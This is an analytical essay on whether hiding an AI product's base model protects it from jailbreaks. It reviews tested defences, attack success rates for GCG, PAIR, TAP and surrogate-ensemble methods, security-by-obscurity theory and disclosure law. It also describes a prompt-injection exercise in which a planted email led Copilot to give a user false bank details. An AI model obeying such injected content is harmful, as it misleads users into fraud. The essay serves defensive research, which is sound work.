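The Gmail study also tested a secret variation against an attacker who adapts to it. Google had published Magika's weights, so the researchers considered using a privately retrained copy in Gmail instead. In line with Kerckhoffs's principle, they assumed that the attacker knew the design and training method, had similar data, and lacked only the secret details of that training run.

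Retraining helped at first. Attacks that changed 10 bytes succeeded about 90% of the time on the published model. When the attacker prepared them on a single surrogate, they succeeded only 35% of the time on a retrained copy. The attacker then trained more surrogates and looked for changes that worked on all of them, which brought the success rate close to that of a direct attack. Secretly changing the network's design as well made attacks harder, but the attacker regained some of the lost success rate by using surrogates with a variety of designs.

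Nasr and colleagues later developed a stronger defence, which Google has deployed in Gmail. Even an attacker with large resources had to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time. A secret variation can therefore be worth having, but testing it against attacks on the old public model greatly overstates its value.

Neither LLM salting nor PGP-Guard has had a comparable test. The test with guessed keys came closest, but the researchers report only the best result from ten separate guesses. They don't report an attack optimised on ten differently transformed copies together, which is the method that worked against Magika. Such an attack would be practical for a small model, since ten copies would take about 120 GPU hours at the rate they give.

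### Attackers who can reach the varied model

The most important gap in the evidence concerns attackers who can query the product. Query-adaptive attacks such as PAIR and TAP don't depend on the public version. Vörös left TAP to future work, and Tan and colleagues tested query-adaptive attacks only on derivatives without PGP-Guard. Queries helped Tan and colleagues' own attack on those derivatives, and might also help it against guarded ones.

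Wertheizer and colleagues tested a related defence called AnchorRep, which trains a small LoRA addition that makes a model represent harmful prompts differently from another public model, called the anchor. Training needs only 30 harmful prompts and takes 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The researchers sent 2,000 GCG prompts from 20 source models to each of five defended models, and at most 1.1% succeeded. Without the defence, 36% of the prompts had succeeded on the Mistral model.

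They then attacked the defended models directly, with full access to their weights. The defence lowered the success rate in 21 of 25 combinations of attack and model, and raised it in none. Success fell by 36 percentage points for GCG on Mistral and by 50 for PAIR on Llama 3. The defence had much less effect on TAP, which still succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 3, compared with 50% before, and was just as successful on Mistral. Attacks that directly alter the model's internal numbers, which require access to the weights, still succeeded 40 to 88% of the time on the two largest models.

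Where AnchorRep stops an attacker who has the defended weights, it has made the model itself more resistant and doesn't need to be secret. A company could then publish the method, the anchor and even the weights. Salting might also make a model more resistant, but a test with old prompts can't show whether the model is more resistant or just different.

AnchorRep's protection may not come from making the model different from the anchor either. When the researchers removed that part of the training on Mistral, the transferred attacks still failed completely. The rest of the training, which includes a term that pushes harmful prompts towards refusal, was evidently enough to stop them. Without that part, the model also refused more harmless requests that looked suspicious, with an increase of 32 percentage points instead of 4.

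An attacker who wants to avoid sending harmful requests to a salted model could try to distill a copy from its answers to harmless ones, as Angell and colleagues did with ordinary models. The copy might not reproduce a change that mainly affects how the model refuses, because answers to harmless requests contain little information about refusals. If so, salting would have an advantage over hiding the model's name. Testing this would only require distilling a salted model and trying attacks developed on the copy against the original.

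## The case for and against relying on concealment

If a company withholds its base model's name but makes no secret change to the model, its defence depends on attackers preparing for the wrong model. The studies in the earlier sections allow a rough estimate of how much protection this gives.

### A worked estimate

With p as the chance that the attacker identifies the base model, and m and u as the success rates with and without the right one, a single attack is again expected to succeed at the rate

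p × m + (1 − p) × u

The table gives this rate in per cent for a strong attack and a weak one.

| Attack | Name public | Name hidden, p = 0.95 | Name hidden, p = 5/22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (m = 75.8, u = 60) | 75.8 | 75.0 | 63.6 |
| Weak (m = 12.4, u = 1.4) | 12.4 | 11.9 | 3.9 |

Both values of m come from Tan and colleagues, who attacked derivatives of Llama 3 8B with PGP and with GCG. The 1.4% is their result for GCG-Ensemble, which used other source models. The 60% is an illustrative figure for PGP using the wrong base model. The values of p are LLMmap's accuracies on unmodified models and on derivatives.

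If the attacker nearly always identifies the model, hiding it lowers the success rate of both weak and strong attacks by less than one percentage point. If the attacker usually misidentifies it, hiding it stops about two thirds of the weak attacks that would have succeeded, but only a sixth of the strong ones.

These inputs come from separate experiments, and nobody has measured all three on one product. Using GCG-Ensemble, a weak attack, also makes concealment look better than it is, because an attacker who doesn't know the base model could choose a better method. Translating requests into other languages succeeded 11.0% of the time on the same derivatives. Using that rate for u reduces the benefit at p = 5/22 from 8.5 points to about one.

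An attacker's set of source models may also include the right one by chance, as happened with GCG-Ensemble and Llama 2 7B.

The table also allows the attacker only one try. Suppose instead that the attacker prepares an attack on each of LLMmap's three most likely candidates and sends all three. If the right model is among them, the chance that at least one attack works is

1 − (1 − m) × (1 − u)²

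and otherwise it is 1 − (1 − u)³. LLMmap ranked the true parent in its top three half the time, so the average is 94.9% for the strong attack and 9.5% for the weak one. This assumes that the tries are independent, which favours the attacker, since some requests probably fail however the attacker words them.

An attacker who knew the base model's name could aim all three tries at that model and would succeed 98.6% of the time with the strong attack. Concealment would then lower the success rate by less than four percentage points, compared with 12 for a single try. With the weak attack, the same attacker would succeed 32.8% of the time, so knowing the name still matters a great deal. But three tries without the name achieve most of the success rate of one try with it. Against weak attacks, concealment mainly makes the attacker use more tries, which helps most if the product limits them.

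A wrong guess may also hinder the attacker less than these figures suggest. Zeng and colleagues' tool separated true parents perfectly from models of other families, but less cleanly from other members of the same family. If attackers make the same kind of mistake, they will often prepare their attack on a close relative of the right model, and attacks sometimes transfer well between relatives.

### What a company gains by saying nothing

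Concealment might be worthwhile even if it reduces the risk of attack only slightly, because leaving a model's name off a web page is free. Safety training, filters and monitoring all cost money and can make a product worse for honest users.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit still updates, gives some support to this view. It describes how attackers collect information about a company's models to tailor attacks to them. Companies often train open-source models further on private data, and an attacker who knows the original can build a more realistic stand-in for the company's version. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this preparation offline, where it is hard to prevent. A defender may therefore have a better chance of interfering earlier, by withholding the information attackers need to start.

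MITRE recommends that companies limit what they publish about the machine learning in their products. *mitre atlas course of action*, a copy of MITRE's recommendations kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, also covers researchers' names, department structures and physical locations, because outsiders could infer technical details from them. Following this advice fully would be a much greater burden than withholding the base model's name. MITRE lists conference papers and engineers' blog posts among the places attackers look, and a company that stops its engineers from publishing may find it harder to hire them.

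Government agencies put more weight on protections that still work after disclosure. The US standards agency, NIST, advised in its 2008 guide to server security that a system's security should not depend on keeping its implementation secret. In its 2023 AI risk framework, it asked companies to monitor the pre-trained models they build on. British and American cybersecurity agencies jointly told developers that year to document, track and protect their models, data and prompts. A company can do all of this without publishing the base model's name, as long as its own security staff know it.

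Hiding the model's name may also force attackers to reveal themselves, since they have to question the product to identify its model. In *Gaming security by obscurity*, Pavlovic (2011) argues more generally that defenders can improve their odds by obscuring their own "type" while studying the attacker's. In game theory, a player's type covers preferences and ways of behaving, as distinct from secrets such as the cards in a hand. Kerckhoffs's principle assumes that the enemy knows the defender's type and lacks only the key, but Pavlovic argues that real attackers often don't know the type either.

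Pavlovic describes a game in which two players with equal forces push against each other's borders. A defender who only pushes back wherever the attacker pushes will lose, because the attacker can see where the defence is weakest, but one who gives up a little ground to observe the attacker can win. Pavlovic calls this a toy model, and it assumes that the attacker takes every bait.

If the argument applies to language models, concealment is more useful to a company that watches for probing. But an attacker who asks only harmless questions, as in AdaptPrint, would get closer to identifying the base model without the company noticing.

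Pavlovic also accepts that reverse engineering usually works too well for anyone to rely on its difficulty. He hopes instead for systems against which attacks are very hard to invent, even if they are easy to run. Keeping a base model's name secret does not make attacks hard to invent, because programs such as GCG can already generate them.

His example of DVD copy protection is closer to what concealment can achieve. Each disc has to contain the key that unlocks it, so the manufacturer hides where the key is. This stopped most people, who had neither the skill nor the interest to look, until programmers worked out the system and released software that anyone could use. Hiding a base model may similarly deter a casual attacker until somebody publishes the model's name.

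### Time after a weakness becomes public

Concealment might be most useful just after someone publishes a new attack on a popular base model. Attackers would probably start with products known to run on that model, so a product with a hidden base model might escape attention for a while. Its maker could use that time to add a filter or retrain, since the product doesn't get the base model developer's fixes automatically.

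Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, found some evidence of such delays. Security experts told him that knowledge of new attacks often spread surprisingly slowly. Many attackers followed a script written by someone else and were stuck if one step failed. Swire concluded that it could make sense to delay announcing a flaw until a fix was ready.

Attackers may be faster now, since a language model can help with the step that failed. The delay is also hard to predict. Cursor's secret lasted only hours, so a company can't rely on concealment to protect it through a month of retraining.

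### Pits and cameras

Swire asks more broadly why soldiers value secrecy while computer security experts distrust it. He compares a secret defence to a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first intruder, but anyone who survives can walk around it next time and tell others where it is. Secrecy therefore works best when attackers can't attack repeatedly, learn from their attempts or share what they learn.

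A public chatbot meets none of the three conditions. An internal email assistant comes closer to meeting them, and if the company built it itself, an attack on it may be close to what Swire calls a first-time attack.

If the company bought the assistant, however, attackers can buy one too. MITRE describes a 2024 exercise in which researchers at the security company Zenity planted false bank details in an email to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the user asked for a supplier's details, Copilot could give the false ones. The email named one of Copilot's search functions, which the researchers couldn't have learned from the name of its base model alone. Swire similarly argues that someone who learns to break one copy of mass-market software may be able to break them all.

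Swire suggests changing defences unpredictably or shipping software in many slightly different versions, so that attackers can't reuse what they have learned. Secret variations of a model follow the same idea. Hiding the base model's name offers less of this protection, because the company can't easily switch to another model once attackers learn the name.

Intruders can pass a hidden surveillance camera repeatedly without learning that it exists. By this reasoning, a company has a better case for hiding how it detects attacks than for hiding its base model. The detection has to be silent, though, because a filter that immediately blocks messages gives a query-adaptive attack the feedback it needs. A system that flags suspicious accounts for later review reveals much less, although it may let the first few attacks through.

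*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) turned these ideas into two questions: how much disclosure helps attackers, and how much it helps defenders. The answers give four cases.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

A chatbot that runs on an unmodified model belongs in the top row, because attackers can easily find out the model's name. If customers would benefit from knowing the name, the company should publish it. A heavily adapted open-weight model inside a company's private assistant belongs in the bottom row. The company should share that model's name with selected outsiders if they could use it for defence, and otherwise keep it completely secret.

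Swire found that disclosure helps defenders most when many outsiders have to act and can't be told without attackers finding out too, as when millions of desktop users need to install a patch. By contrast, the maker of a hosted AI product can replace the model or add a filter without customers having to do anything, which favours concealment. But customers still make some security decisions. They choose which documents the assistant can read and whether it can send emails or make payments, and they might choose more cautiously if they knew about a weakness.

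### Who finds the flaws first

The usual argument against secrecy is that it deters people who would report flaws more than people who would exploit them. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) gives a mathematical version. In its model, hackers choose which system to examine. Good hackers report a flaw so that someone can fix it, and bad hackers exploit or sell it. Examining an open system is free, while examining a closed one costs something.

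If n hackers examine the same system, the chance that hacker i finds a flaw first is

w(sᵢ) / [w(s₁) + … + w(sₙ)]

where s is a hacker's skill and w increases with skill. Good and bad hackers are equally skilled on average, but bad ones tend to gain more from a discovery.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that examining a closed system costs a hacker 10 and gives an even chance of being the first to find a flaw. A good hacker who values the discovery at 15 can expect to lose 2.5, which is half of 15 minus the cost of 10. A bad hacker who could sell the flaw for 100 can expect to gain 40, and so keeps examining the system after the good hacker has looked elsewhere.

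Park and Park prove that this happens in every equilibrium, meaning every outcome in which no hacker would gain by switching, provided some hackers examine closed systems. If 20% of all hackers are bad, they account for more than 20% of the value of the flaws found first in closed systems, and less than 20% in open ones. With enough hackers, a bad hacker is also more likely to be the first to find the flaw in any closed system than in any open one.

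That stronger result depends on enough hackers examining each system. With five expected per system, the chance that nobody examines it is below 0.7%, but a small shop's assistant may not attract even one, and secrecy could then mean that nobody bothers to look. The proof also requires that at least some good hackers can examine open systems at no cost. Park and Park say that the result doesn't immediately carry over if examining any open system has some cost for everyone, though they still expect open systems to be safer in practice.

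The argument that concealment keeps well-meaning researchers from finding flaws applies only partly to a hidden base model. Anyone can study Kimi K2.5, whether or not a product names it, so concealing the name doesn't stop these researchers from finding weaknesses in the base model. It does make it harder for them to warn the companies that use the model. The argument applies more directly to flaws in the company's additions, such as fine-tuning, a system prompt and tools, because a researcher who knows the base model can compare it with the product and see more quickly what the additions have changed.

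Defenders of concealment can reasonably answer that openness, as Park and Park define it, includes paying researchers for reports and promising not to sue them. A company can do both without naming its base model, or can give the name only to researchers who join its programme.

Secrecy may also make the company careless. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a well-protected system's design can make an attacker's work harder, but they object to using secrecy as the main protection because it is risky and can give a false sense of security. In the worked estimate, a company that tested only the weak attack might see a 3.9% success rate and decide that it didn't need a better filter, while the strong attack would succeed more than 60% of the time. The company could avoid this mistake by testing the product as though attackers already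 knew its base model, while still keeping the model's name private.

### Matching a weakness to a product

When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, the public notice usually lists the affected versions so that users can check whether they have one. This works badly if users don't know what a product contains. In December 2021, after the discovery of a serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging component, many organisations had to search for Log4j in software they had bought.

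Concealing the base model makes it harder for customers to assess their own risk. If someone published an attack that works on most derivatives of a particular open-weight model, customers would not know whether their product was affected, or whether to restrict the assistant's access to confidential files. They could ask the supplier, but they would have to trust the answer and ask again each time a new attack was published.

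Hiding base models also makes it harder for researchers to warn everyone affected by a flaw. Hall and colleagues describe coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after allowing time for a fix. They point out that it is often unclear whom to tell about a flaw in an AI model. If the model reveals its training data, for instance, the people to warn might include its developer, the owner of the data and the people described in it. Companies that have built products on the model are harder to identify if they conceal that they use it. Reporting the flaw to the developer of an open-weight model may not reach them either, because the developer doesn't necessarily know who has downloaded it.

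Attacking a product directly is the best way to test the finished system, and an auditor can do that without knowing the base model. But no auditor can try every attack, and knowing the base model would show them which published results to check first. Also, if a company can replace the base model without telling anyone, the auditor can't know whether the audit's results still apply.

The case for secrecy is stronger when a flaw is hard to fix. Publishing a software flaw usually leads to a patch, but a weakness in a language model may survive further safety training, and attackers can keep using what they learned. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI might resemble biosecurity more than computer security for this reason. The difficulty of fixing these flaws is a good reason to withhold working attack prompts, but a weaker reason to hide the model's identity from customers, who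 may need to live with the flaw for longer and limit the damage it can do.

### What companies have to disclose

Laws and licences already limit how much a company can hide, though they often require it to inform only particular people. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build products on it. This helps those companies understand the base model, but doesn't require them to name it to the public. Many open-source models are exempt, though their developers have to publish much of the relevant information anyway.

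For uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring, the product's provider must also keep a technical file for regulators. The file must describe any pre-trained systems from other companies and how the provider used or changed them. Regulators must protect trade secrets in what they receive. People have a right to know that they are talking to an AI system, but no general right to know which base model it uses.

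Companies that heavily retrain a model may have to disclose its name. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company generally becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. The provider must then publish a summary of the training data, and the Commission's form has a field for the names of the models it modified. Composer 2 might meet the threshold if it counts as general-purpose, since Cursor's training used about three times as much compute as the base model's. Heavy retraining also makes a base model harder to identify from outside, so the rule could reveal the name where concealment would otherwise work best.

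An AI bill of materials is a list of the models, datasets and software in a product. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for software lists, both have fields for AI models. A customer's security team can automatically compare the list with new reports of weaknesses. The company doesn't have to publish the list. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, for example, requires makers of many digital products to keep a list of software components but doesn't require them to publish it.

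A company that wants to conceal its base model has to check a model's licence before choosing it, because some licences require disclosure. The licence for Llama 3, the base model in the worked estimate, requires products built on it to display "Built with Meta Llama 3" on a website, in the interface or in the documentation. Kimi K2.5's licence has a similar requirement for large products. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 require notices to accompany copies of the model, so the requirement doesn't apply to a company that only runs the model on its own servers.

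Companies also keep secrets for commercial reasons. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, a follow-up to Swire's model, separates whether secrecy keeps attackers out from whether it helps a company beat its competitors. If a customer asks whether hiding the base model keeps attackers out, the company should not answer with its commercial reasons for hiding it.

### Telling customers but not the public

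A company could keep its base model's name off its website but give it to regulators, auditors and business customers under a confidentiality agreement. This corresponds to Swire's information-sharing case. Customers could then follow reports about the model, and an attacker would still have to identify it or find someone willing to reveal it.

The secret becomes less reliable as more people learn it. If each of n customers has a chance q of leaking the name to attackers, and they act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

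1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each customer who is told the model's identity independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 18% with 20 customers and 87% with 200. Without a leak, an attacker still has a 5 in 22 chance of identifying the model. Complete concealment was worth about 12 points against the strong attack. That benefit would fall to about 10 points if 20 customers were told, and to less than two if 200 were.

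A supplier with a few large clients can tell all of them which base model its product uses and still keep most of the small benefit of concealment. If the maker of a public chatbot told every subscriber, attackers would soon find out too, so the maker might as well publish the name.
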